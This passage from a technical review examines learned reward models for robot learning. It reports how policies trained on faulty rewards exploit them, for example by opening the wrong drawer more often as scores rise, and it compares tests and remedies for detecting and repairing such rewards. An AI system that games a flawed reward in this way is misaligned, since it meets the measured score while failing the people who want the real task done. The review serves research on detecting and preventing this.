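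Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consists mostly of successful demonstrations. To test this, they added examples of failure to GVL's prompt without retraining it. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Videos of real failures raised agreement by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding rewards for each frame raised it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. This shows that a model can learn what counts as bad in a known task, but the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may not carry over to new ones.

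One objection is that no amount of data would make the scores reliable, because cameras miss things such as contact force. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged these runs accurately without such measurements.

### Training a policy on the score

A wrong score does more harm when a policy trains on it than when someone uses it to sort videos. In the drawer experiments in *CriticHack*, training on Robometer or RoboReward made a robot open the wrong drawer more often, even as its success rate rose. Luo and colleagues took a policy that had already had some reinforcement learning and compared its outcomes from the same starting positions before and after further training. Across five training runs, 302 trials that had failed without opening the wrong drawer became successes, and another 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

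The average scores fit the rule that training makes a behavior more common if it scores higher than the runs it can replace. On trials from the policy before it had trained on any learned reward, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all trials.

Combining several of Robometer's outputs did not fix the problem. Its developers recommend a reward that adds predicted progress to a small penalty for every step, and they end the run once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. Luo and colleagues found that 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with only 73% of real successes. Training on the recommended reward raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points.

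These results are consistent with RRM-Bench-1K, where Robometer gave false credit to 9% of 34 failures. Those failures came from many tasks, and none resulted from optimizing the score. If even one kind of failure scores well, a policy trained on that score will produce more of it.

**A reward that predicts success instead of progress.** Most of the models above learned from labels that rise with time. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, train a model called eVTA₀ on a different quantity, the probability that the run will end in success given everything that has happened so far:

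$$r_t = P(\text{success} \mid o_0, o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

where o₀ to o_t are the images up to time t. The training data are runs by a robot policy, about half of them failures, with a label only for how each run ended. At the last step, the model's target is that outcome. At every earlier step, the target is a slowly updated copy's own prediction one step later. Repeated training passes the outcome backward through the run. Wu and colleagues also give failed runs that came close to success a target somewhat above zero.

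The true probability has a property that a progress label lacks:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r_{t+1} \mid o_0, \ldots, o_t\,] = r_t$$

If the chance of success is 60% now, the estimate one step later must average 60% over everything that could happen next. It rises if the grasp holds and falls if it slips. A progress label based on elapsed time rises in both cases. Elapsed time can still help predict the outcome, for example when a run is close to its time limit and the robot has barely started.

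Wu and colleagues compared eVTA₀ with a version of Robometer that they had trained further on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Robometer had the higher VOC on successful demonstrations (0.98 versus 0.84), but eVTA₀'s score fell more consistently when the demonstrations were played backward (a correlation of 0.77 versus 0.61). eVTA₀ was also better at ranking a mixture of successful and failed runs (a tau-a of 0.98 versus 0.85).

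They then trained the same starting policy on different rewards, with 6,400 practice runs per reward. The table shows how the success rate changed on the longest LIBERO tasks.

| Reward | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| eVTA₀ | +10.8 |
| Hand-written reward | +2.2 |
| Success signal at the end of the run only | −1.4 |
| Robometer | −13.8 |

On the other three groups of LIBERO tasks, eVTA₀ raised success by 5.4 to 13.8 points and did best on average. The experiment used one random seed per setting, so differences of a few points are weak evidence, but the fall with Robometer is much larger.

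The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting success instead of progress, because the two models also differed in other ways. eVTA₀ had trained on 1,600 runs by a similar policy in the same simulator, so its training data included the kinds of mistake that the policy makes. Robometer's further training instead used 400 demonstrations and 452 failures made by disturbing demonstrations. Wu and colleagues also subtract 1 from eVTA₀'s output to avoid favoring long runs.

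### Why real robots still improve

Despite these faults, developers of reward models report large gains on real robots. Huang and colleagues tested RynnValue on four tasks with a two-armed robot, including moving a steak from a pan to a plate with a spatula. None of the tasks, objects or scenes appear in RynnValue's training data.

| Use of RynnValue | Success rate in comparison | Success rate with RynnValue |
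|---|---|---|
| Reward for practice on the robot | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Reward for learning from stored runs | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Removing poor segments from demonstrations before copying them | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Choosing among candidate actions, with no further training | 67.5% | 80.0% |

The top two rows show comparisons with the strongest alternative method. Robometer reports success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative in each of several uses, including practice on a robot and filtering of demonstrations. These multiples depend heavily on how weak the alternative is. Wu and colleagues had a real arm pick a carrot off a moving conveyor and stack shuttlecocks. After two rounds of updating both eVTA₀ and the policy on new runs, success was 20 to 26 percentage points higher than at the start. Success was 8 to 12 points higher when the reward was updated between rounds than when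 it was trained once on the same 100 runs, a difference of four to six successes in the 50 trials per task.

Filtering demonstrations and choosing among actions require only a correct ranking, not a score that reacts to every setback. Some models rank whole runs well on RRM-Bench-1K. But ranking finished runs is easier than ranking actions before their consequences are known, so the benchmark supports the filtering results more directly than the action-selection results.

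When the policy does train on the score, much of the improvement comes from easy cases. Policies with low success rates usually fail by missing the object or stopping halfway, and even a crude score is higher for runs that look like progress. In the drawer experiments, training on Robometer's score raised success almost three quarters as much as training on the simulator's measure of completion.

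How a developer turns the score into a reward also matters. Huang and colleagues use RynnValue's estimate of the time remaining as a potential for reward shaping. If the underlying reward for success is correct, this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so errors in the estimate can only slow learning or temporarily misdirect it. Training directly on the raw score doesn't have this protection.

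Liang and colleagues argue in their survey that a reward also needs to be more accurate the harder training optimizes against it. Luo and colleagues observed this in a simpler version of the drawer task, where the policy's network stayed fixed and training only chose which of 24 stored noise sequences the policy used to generate its movements. In two training runs with Robometer as the reward, the choice narrowed to the few highest-scoring sequences, wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and success fell.

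## How can a wrong reward be detected before it is used?

A reward that wrongly favors redness passes a test on held-out pairs, because those pairs have the same correlations as the training pairs. Better tests use something outside the dataset, such as a new recording, a second reward for comparison, or a policy trained on the learned reward.

### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair tests one suspected cue. The tester records two cases, one that succeeds at the task without the cue and one that has the cue but fails, such as picking up a large blue box and picking up a small red one, and checks which case the learned reward scores higher. The tester knows which choice is right, so the test doesn't need the true reward. The color swaps of Hwang and colleagues are an example.

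Even a few pairs are informative. A reward that can't tell the boxes apart has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of ranking ten swapped pairs correctly, assuming the pairs come from ten different scenes. Ten recordings of the same two boxes in the same place provide little more evidence than one.

A simulator can recolor objects easily, but on a real robot someone has to stage the scene again or search existing runs for suitable cases. Liang and colleagues searched real runs to build the four suites of their robot benchmark. Each contrast pair specifies only which run should score higher (the run that removed the stain must score above the run that only moved the rag) or, where the camera can't see the outcome, that the model should decline to judge. Because no pair specifies an exact score, the same pairs can test models that predict a probability of success and models that predict the seconds remaining.

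*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) also tests learned rewards on hand-made inputs, including some that might never occur naturally. These inputs can separate cues that always occur together in real scenes. But a network may be responding to an image's strangeness instead of the cue, so a real recording is stronger evidence where one is possible.

Contrast pairs miss any cue that nobody suspected. A team worried about color would not have recorded a spoon behind the patient's head, the position where the Feeding reward was wrong.

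### Controls that ignore the video

Researchers can check a test of rewards by also running it on a control, a predictor that deliberately lacks the information a sound reward would need. If the control does well, passing the test is not evidence that a reward is sound. For example, Liang and colleagues' clock had a perfect value-order correlation without using any images.

The paper also included a control that always predicts that the task has advanced. By its counts, 15,679 of the 17,381 scored steps were advances, so this control is right 90.2% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the most accurate real model. Accuracy is therefore not a useful measure here, and detecting setbacks needs its own score.

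Another reference score adds credit for each completed action and never withdraws it. Liang and colleagues used it to look for models that reward the action instead of its result. Among general-purpose models given two frames at a time, the top three predicted progress more often when the robot had completed an action without improving the task state than when it had completed no action and the task state had not changed.

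The same method works for other suspected cues, such as the length of the run or the background with the robot cropped out. One can train a copy of the reward on the cue alone. If the copy ranks held-out pairs as well as the full reward does, the test set can't show that the full reward uses anything else. The full reward may still not rely on the cue, but the result shows where contrast pairs are needed, and the method requires no new recordings.

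### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which inputs most affect a network's output. Michaud and colleagues applied two kinds to learned rewards, one that uses the gradient and one that covers part of the input and records how much the reward changes. In a grid world, a learned reward depended mainly on the image after a step and hardly on the image before it, which suggested that the network computed the reward differently than they expected. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and hand-made inputs to test them.

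Tien and colleagues extended the method to every step of a run:

1. Run the policy trained on the learned reward and record each step.
2. Pass the steps through the reward network with its weights frozen, and compute the gradient of the output with respect to each input.
3. Compute the range of each input over the run.
4. Look for inputs with a gradient of the wrong sign, and for irrelevant inputs where the gradient times the range is large.

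The feature's range matters because a small gradient can have a large effect when the feature takes large values. The Reacher reward put only a slight weight on angular velocity, but that weight had a large effect once the arm spun fast. Ranges taken from the recordings would have made the velocity look harmless.

Gradients also describe the reward only near the point where they are computed. The Feeding reward's gradient with respect to the spoon's position is wrong only behind the mouth, so a gradient map of the recordings looks fine.

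With camera images, a saliency map shows where the network is sensitive but not which property it uses. The pixels of a red box may be highlighted whether the reward depends on the box's color or its size. Another limitation is that reinforcement learning researchers typically make these maps for a single agent in a few situations and inspect them by eye, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

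### Randomizing the robot's actions

Correlations in recordings can't show which inputs the robot affects. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden factor drives both the robot's action and a distractor. If the noise in both has a variance of 0.01, the distractor's correlation with the action is 0.99. A state variable that the action does affect, but with noise of variance 1, has a correlation of only 0.71, so choosing inputs by correlation would favor the distractor.

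The method compares 80 runs of a simple probing policy with 80 runs of random actions, each 200 steps long. For each input, it measures the average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps and tests statistically whether that change differs between the two sets. Random actions break the link between the hidden factor and the action, so an input that the robot can't affect should behave the same way in both sets.

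Liu, Cheng and Bogdan developed this method to choose inputs for policies, not rewards. In 11 of 12 simulated settings, policies given only the selected inputs did as well as policies given only the true state. On the hardest version of one reaching task, policies had an average return of 907 with the selected inputs and 8 with all the inputs.

Applied to a learned reward, the method could show that the score depends on something the robot can't control, such as a lamp. But a feature's relevance to the task doesn't depend on whether the robot can control it. The patient's mouth matters for feeding although the robot can't move it, and joint spin doesn't matter for reaching although the robot can produce it. The test also wouldn't rule out color or size in the box example, because the robot chooses which box it picks up. The method requires a simulator or a robot that can safely take random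 actions, and it works on separate measurements, not raw pixels.

### EPIC: the distance between two rewards

If the true reward is available, as in a simulator, researchers can compare the learned reward with it directly, but subtracting one from the other is misleading. For any reward R, the rewards 0.001R and −0.001R are almost equal, yet the best policy under one is the worst under the other. Shaping can also make two rewards with the same best policy look completely different.

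Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores both shaping and scale. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here the robot goes from state s to s′ by taking action a, and S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently at random. Suppose someone has added the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R. The average γR(s′, A, S′) then contains −γΦ(s′), which cancels the γΦ(s′) in the shaping term. Subtracting the average R(s, A, S′) adds Φ(s), which cancels the −Φ(s). The last average removes the remaining constant.

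The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they agree up to scale and shaping, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are opposites. It is calculated from their correlation over a chosen set of steps, the *coverage distribution*, and can depend heavily on that choice.

In Feeding, the true reward is −|d| and the learned one is −d, where d is how far the spoon is in front of the mouth. Both depend only on the position, so the conversion turns each into γ times the reward at the new position, minus a constant. Neither γ nor the constant affects the correlation. The table varies the share of positions that lie behind the mouth and assumes that positions on each side are spread evenly within 10 cm of it.

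| Positions behind the mouth | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Half | 0 | 0.71 |

Every row uses the same two reward functions. If the spoon is never behind the mouth in the recordings, EPIC computed on them can't distinguish a dangerous reward from the true one.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, to exploit this. In their maze, Mirage equals the true reward except near one rarely visited place, where it is higher than at the goal. They also tested a reward learned with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together.

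| Reward | Distance, random behavior | Distance, expert behavior | Distance, mixture of both | Return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| AIRL | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | below 0.001 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

With random or expert behavior alone, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than another reward that trains a good policy. Mixing the two kinds of behavior reveals the fault, because the expert actions get the agent around the wall and the random actions then take it off the direct path. EPIC also detected the bad AIRL reward under all three kinds of coverage. Judging that reward by the policy trained alongside it would have missed the fault, because the policy performed well, with a return of −5.4.

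Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the harm. Under the true reward, the loss from optimizing the learned one is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D$$

where ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward and K is the largest factor by which either reward's optimal policy takes a step more often than the coverage distribution includes it. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, rewards of size 1 and the smallest possible K, which is 1, a distance of 0.1 allows a loss of 160, when the best and worst possible totals differ by at most 200. And if the policy spends its time where there are hardly any recordings, K is very large.

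### What EPIC found on rewards learned from preferences

Tien and colleagues computed EPIC distances to the true reward twice, once on the recordings used for reward learning and once on the steps that policies took during reinforcement learning.

| Learned reward | Distance on recordings | Distance on the policy's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels with errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
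| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Food included in the inputs | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food left out of the inputs | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The reward learned from noisy labels looked closer to the true reward than the other reward did on the recordings, but farther from it on the policy's steps. The same happened with the larger network. In both cases, choosing the reward that was closer on the recordings would have picked the worse one.

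The differences for noisy labels are small, about 0.03, and are averaged over only three random seeds. But the recordings already mixed expert and random actions, much as Gleave and colleagues recommend. In the maze, good coverage meant that the robot wandered off the path, but for Feeding it would have to include a spoon behind the head, which expert and random actions both rarely produce.

EPIC did detect the reward that lacked information about the food, even on the recordings. That reward was wrong about ordinary runs, in which food fell off the spoon, so EPIC could detect the error without examples of unusual behavior.

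### Newer distances

EPIC's averages pair states at random, so they include steps that can't happen. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between cells. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. A hand-written reward has a sensible value for the impossible moves, but a learned reward was never trained on them. The paper proposes a distance with extra averaging terms that works better when the data include only a small share of the possible steps.

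*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) describes DARD, which instead uses a model of the environment to average over steps that are nearly possible. On the Reacher arm, a policy trained on a reward fitted to numerical scores had a return of 82.3, and one trained on a reward fitted to preferences had a return of 32.8. EPIC wrongly put the preference reward closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165, against 0.182 for the other), while DARD ordered them correctly (0.064 against 0.050). However, DARD needs an accurate model of the environment, and it is unreliable when neighboring steps have almost the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of robots with short time steps and a reward for being near a goal, and much of the Feeding reward is of this kind.

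*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances between rewards, also named STARC, that ignore even differences in how a reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes. The paper proves that, with finitely many states and actions, a small STARC distance is both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

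Estimating the distance from samples is harder. On Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, though the real distance is 0. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed true reward. The order is right, so the estimate can rank candidates, but a single estimate isn't enough to show that a reward is correct. Nyanhongo and colleagues point out that STARC also needs estimates of long-run value, which can take as much computation as the policy training that such distances are meant to avoid.

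All of these distances need a reference reward, so they suit datasets that include the true reward (*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). When the true reward is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest either using a proxy reward trained on a much larger set of human data or comparing several learned rewards with one another. They reason that a result reached by many methods is more likely to be right. But agreement is weak evidence when the methods share a dataset, because they may all learn the same wrong feature, such as redness when the training data contains only large red boxes.

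### Agreement with people's rankings

People can also stand in for the true reward by ranking runs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) writes as

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the people order the same way, and Q is the number they order the opposite way. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the people. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. If people rank ten pairs and the reward orders eight the same way, orders one the opposite way and ties one, the coefficient is 7/√90 ≈ 0.74.

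*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient because training policies was impractical in its environments, and argues that ranking all the runs is more informative than looking only at the best ones. The coefficient requires a large and varied set of runs, and even then it can be high despite a fatal error. Suppose a reward ranks 100 runs perfectly, except that it puts the worst one at the top. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong and the coefficient is 0.96, but a policy trained on this reward will imitate the worst run.

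*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a paper on language models, points out that comparing average rewards misses differences among the highest-scoring answers, which affect training most. It compares the whole distributions of the learned and reference rewards on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 training steps. A simple precaution with any reward is to watch the few runs it scores highest.

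### Divergence from the training data

A large KL divergence between the recordings and the policy's steps is another warning sign. To estimate it, Tien and colleagues trained their classifier on 50 runs from each source. The classifier's output estimates the logarithm of how many times more common a step is in one set than in the other. They averaged this output over each set to estimate the KL divergence in each direction, then added the two.

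If both sets have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, this sum is the squared distance between their centers, measured in standard deviations. The Feeding value of 4.7 then corresponds to a shift of about 2.2 standard deviations, and the value of 45.7 for the reward without the food corresponds to about 6.8. The method does not need the true reward or new labels, but it needs a trained policy and a safe place to run it.

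The divergence is mainly useful for finding the steps farthest from the recordings, so that people can look at them. If the recordings show mediocre behavior, a policy that does the task well must depart from them, so a large divergence doesn't prove that the reward is bad. A bad reward can also produce a small divergence if it reinforces a failure that the starting policy already produced. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, the starting policy sometimes opened the wrong drawer, and the trained policies did so more often.

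### Trial optimization

The most direct test is to train a policy on the learned reward in a simulator and look at what it does. If it behaves badly, the learned reward should also be used to score a known good run, such as a demonstration, for comparison. Tien and colleagues' HalfCheetah results include three different outcomes. Each cell lists the policy trained on the learned reward first and the policy trained on the true reward second.

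| Training pairs | Learned reward | True reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 / 1,101 | 1,627 / 3,447 | The learned reward is wrong |
| 7,140 | 684 / 676 | 2,968 / 3,447 | The learned reward barely separates them |
| 52,326 | 191 / 816 | 1,237 / 3,447 | Policy training failed |

The third policy did worst under the true reward, although its reward was the soundest. Outside a benchmark, the true reward is not available, so a person has to judge which run is better.

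A good policy doesn't prove that the reward is right. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The policy goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B. The EPIC distance between two rewards can detect such differences. In a small grid with a cliff, two rewards led to the same best path when the agent never slipped, but to different best paths when it could slip. The EPIC distance between them was 0.27.

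| Test | What it needs | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast pairs | New or altered recordings and a label for each pair | Reliance on a suspected cue | Cues that nobody suspected |
| Controls | Only the existing test set | A test that a useless reward can pass | Whether the reward itself is wrong |
| Saliency maps with ranges | The reward network and runs of a policy trained on it | Inputs with a surprising sign or a large effect | Which property of an image matters |
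| Random actions | A simulator or a safe robot | Inputs that the robot can't affect | Irrelevant inputs that it can affect |
| EPIC, DARD, STARC | The true reward or a trusted substitute | Differences on the steps compared | Differences on all other steps |
| Agreement with people's rankings | A varied set of ranked runs | Wrong rankings of ordinary behavior | A few bad runs with very high scores |
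| KL divergence | A trained policy and its runs | Behavior unlike the recordings | Failures that resemble the recordings |
| Trial optimization | A simulator, a good run and a judge | Bad behavior that scores above good behavior | Faults that appear only in other conditions or after longer training |

### An order for the tests when the true reward is unknown

The cheapest tests can guide the more expensive ones:

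1. Run the controls on the existing test set. If the clock, the length of the run or the background alone does about as well as the reward, disregard the accuracy figure.
2. List the suspects, using saliency maps and whatever else differs between the good and bad recordings.
3. Record contrast pairs for each suspect, starting with the cue whose control did best.
4. Ask people to rank a varied set of runs that includes deliberate failures and a robot that does nothing. Check the reward's agreement with them, then watch the runs it scores highest.
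5. Train a policy in simulation, compare its learned reward with that of a demonstration, and look at the steps farthest from the recordings. Any new bad behavior becomes a contrast pair, and the tests start again from step 3.
6. Move to the real robot gradually. Liang and colleagues recommend starting with choosing among candidate actions, rejecting known bad behavior and making controlled policy updates, and leaving full optimization for last because it puts the most pressure on the reward.

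## What makes a learned reward ignore the wrong features?

If a contrast pair exposes a faulty reward, adding the pair to the training data can also help repair the reward. Remedies differ mainly in the information they add to the recordings. That information can come from a case where the cue appears without success or success occurs without the cue, from differences between demonstrators, or from a person who knows which features matter.

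### Comparisons that break the correlation

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called Confusing Minigrid. In three of its six grid worlds, the agent walks to a goal while holding a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there ends up with calm water, so a reward for calm water fits these runs as well as a reward for reaching the goal. A policy trained on the calm-water reward can stop anywhere.

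In each of the other three worlds, a pattern holds 90% of the time in training and disappears in testing. In Lava-Position, the goal is in one particular place. In Go to Door, the right door is in the upper wall, and in Fetch, the key to fetch is yellow.

Their method, IMPEC, chooses which stored runs a person should rank. Its reward model keeps a range of plausible values for each weight, so the researchers can draw several reward functions from it and see where the functions disagree. Suppose one function rewards calm water and another rewards reaching the goal. Both give the top rank to a run that stops at the goal, so a person's ranking of that run would add nothing. The first gives the top rank to a run that stops in a corner, and the second gives that run the bottom rank. A person's ranking of the corner run would supply one full bit of information about which function is right, so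 IMPEC would select that run.

IMPEC then inserts the run into a sorted list. Finding its place among 29 others takes about five comparisons, and its position implies the results of all 29 possible comparisons. On Lava-Position, 600 questions produced 791 labels with IMPEC and 594 with randomly chosen pairs.

The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the resulting policies' true return over five seeds. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

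| World | Standard preference learning | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 0.37 |

On Lava, the standard method's returns vary so much because some seeds learned the goal and others learned the spurious cue. IMPEC mostly reduced the number of seeds that learned the cue. Every method, including two other ways of choosing informative comparisons, failed on Go to Door.

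The statistical evidence is weak, since only Lava-Position has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. In a follow-up with 25 seeds, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 with the standard method (p = 0.082). Choosing informative pairs without sorting them did not help, since it also led to 6 failures.

IMPEC can find a counterexample only if the stored runs contain one. In Confusing Minigrid they do, which is probably why more data eventually helped the standard method too. The standard method still failed on some seeds with six times as many comparisons as IMPEC, and it needed ten times as many to become as consistent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that IMPEC may also be sensitive to annotators' mistakes, and they kept the error rate low in their experiments. One wrong answer during sorting can put a run in the wrong half of the list, and every label derived from that position may then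 be wrong.

If the stored runs contain no counterexample, the policy may produce one. To test this, Tien and colleagues trained a reward and a policy, then took ten runs from the policy. They used the true reward to label every pair of new runs and every pairing of a new run with a stored one. They then trained both networks a little further and repeated the process 50 times. At the end, the reward still had a very low test error, but the policy still did badly.

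They describe the trial as preliminary and don't explain the result. Each round may have corrected the flaw that the current policy was exploiting, and the next policy may then have exploited another. They also kept adjusting the same networks and never trained a reward from scratch. New labels can still help, since Wu and colleagues got better policies on a real robot arm when they updated their reward on new runs between rounds.

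### Moving the object instead of the robot

A person can also create the missing case on the spot. Suppose someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop because they don't want the arm near it. The drag also moves the arm farther from the cup beside the laptop, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the drag. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person move the laptop instead and keep the robot's motion fixed, so only the laptop can explain the edit.

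The person works in extended reality, which overlays a virtual robot and objects on what they see. Each correction is a *trace*, a sequence of scenes that runs from very bad to acceptable. A network learns a cost that falls along every trace, using the Bradley–Terry model to compare scenes. The person can also change an object's properties, for example by swapping an empty cup for a full one. In the box example, they could repaint the large box blue.

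The most relevant experiment put a cup next to a laptop, but only the laptop affected the true cost. When the traces came from moving the robot, all the models learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood, without learning that the laptop was the reason. When the traces came from moving the laptop, one model learned a cost close to the true one.

That model received hand-built inputs for each object, including its type and its position relative to the robot's hand. Two models that had to work out these relations themselves marked too wide an area as costly. An older method, whose inputs had less information about the scene, could not link the cost to the laptop. A good correction therefore helps only if the reward model's inputs can represent what changed.

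Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and plan a user study. They compared the learned costs with the true ones but did not train a policy. Their experiment shows that edits can resolve the ambiguity, but it did not test whether people would make good edits or whether a robot would behave well afterward.

### Rewards that have to hold for every demonstrator

Recordings from several people may contain the information needed to rule out a cue, because the goal is the same for everyone but how strongly the cue correlates with success can vary from person to person. Pooling the recordings hides this variation.

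Suppose two annotators each prefer the larger box 80% of the time. The preferred box is red in 95% of the first annotator's pairs and 75% of the second's. In the pooled data, color predicts the preferred box 85% of the time and size 80%, so a reward restricted to one feature would use color. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting score gap between a red and a blue box is 2.9 for the first annotator and 1.1 for the second, so no single color reward fits both. A single size reward does, with a gap of 1.4 between a large and a small box.

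*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) turns this observation into a penalty. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{e}\left[L_e(r) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}L_e(w\cdot r)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where L_e is the loss on group e, r is the reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared term measures how much the loss on that group would change if someone rescaled the reward slightly. It is zero if the reward already has the best scale for that group. For the color reward fitted to the pooled pairs, the derivative is −0.17 for the first annotator and 0.17 for the second. For the size reward it is zero for both.

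*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies the invariance penalty to inverse reinforcement learning, treating each source of demonstrations as a separate group. In a small grid world, three groups of experts took different paths from one corner to the opposite one, and one group supplied most of the recordings. Standard inverse reinforcement learning overfitted to the recorded paths, even with a penalty on large weights. With the invariance penalty, the reward reflected all the routes and depended less on which group took which path.

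They then learned rewards for five simulated robots from ten expert runs each, randomly changed the robots' body mass, and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The table shows the true returns of the policies trained on rewards learned with AIRL. The smoothness penalty is general-purpose and does not take the groups into account.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty | Expert |
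|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,340 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,788 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty did about as well, so much of the gain there may come from regularizing the reward in any way. The experts differed only in the random noise added to their actions, and the researchers did not add a misleading cue. They chose the penalty strengths for each robot by how well the resulting policies performed, and measuring that requires a true reward. They say the method's main limitation is that λ depends on the data and the environment.

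The approach assumes that every expert is nearly optimal for one shared goal and that the demonstrations are kept separate by source. It can't help if all the sources share the misleading cue. For example, if every demonstrator always takes a large red box, the color reward fits each group equally well and has no higher penalty than the size reward. If the experts have different goals, the penalty may discard features that matter to only some of them.

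The method can also fail when there are too few groups. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, for linear models, there must be more groups than misleading features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses only misleading features can have a lower training loss than the best predictor that ignores them. If the misleading features were color, lighting and background, a project would need at least four groups. For nonlinear models, the method fails unless the training groups cover nearly the full range of situations that might occur.

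*Invariant Risk Minimization* reports more encouraging results, as two groups were often enough in its experiments. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of the penalty, which Ovinnikov and colleagues use, can miss the right features even on very simple problems. It can then generalize worse than ordinary training, and it is very sensitive to which samples are in the data.

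### People who know what matters

The person giving a demonstration usually knows which parts of the scene are relevant, so researchers can ask. The crudest way to use the answer is to delete the irrelevant inputs. This fixed much of the problem in Reacher but not in Feeding, where the reward depended on a relevant input in the wrong way. Deletion also fails badly if the person deletes the wrong input. The ReCouPLe method of Hwang and colleagues avoids deletion by using written reasons to steer the reward toward the feature named in the reason.

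Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, ask a language model to work out the relevant inputs from an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop". Their robot arm carries a coffee mug past a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. The language model marks each number j as relevant (m_j = 1) or not (m_j = 0). Training then adds the term

$$\lambda\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|$$

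where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to input j. The term penalizes the reward for changing when an irrelevant input changes, but the input stays available, so a wrong mark does less damage than deletion. In the experiments, deletion worked well when the marks were perfect and poorly when they came from the language model. With the softer penalty, the reward learned well from either.

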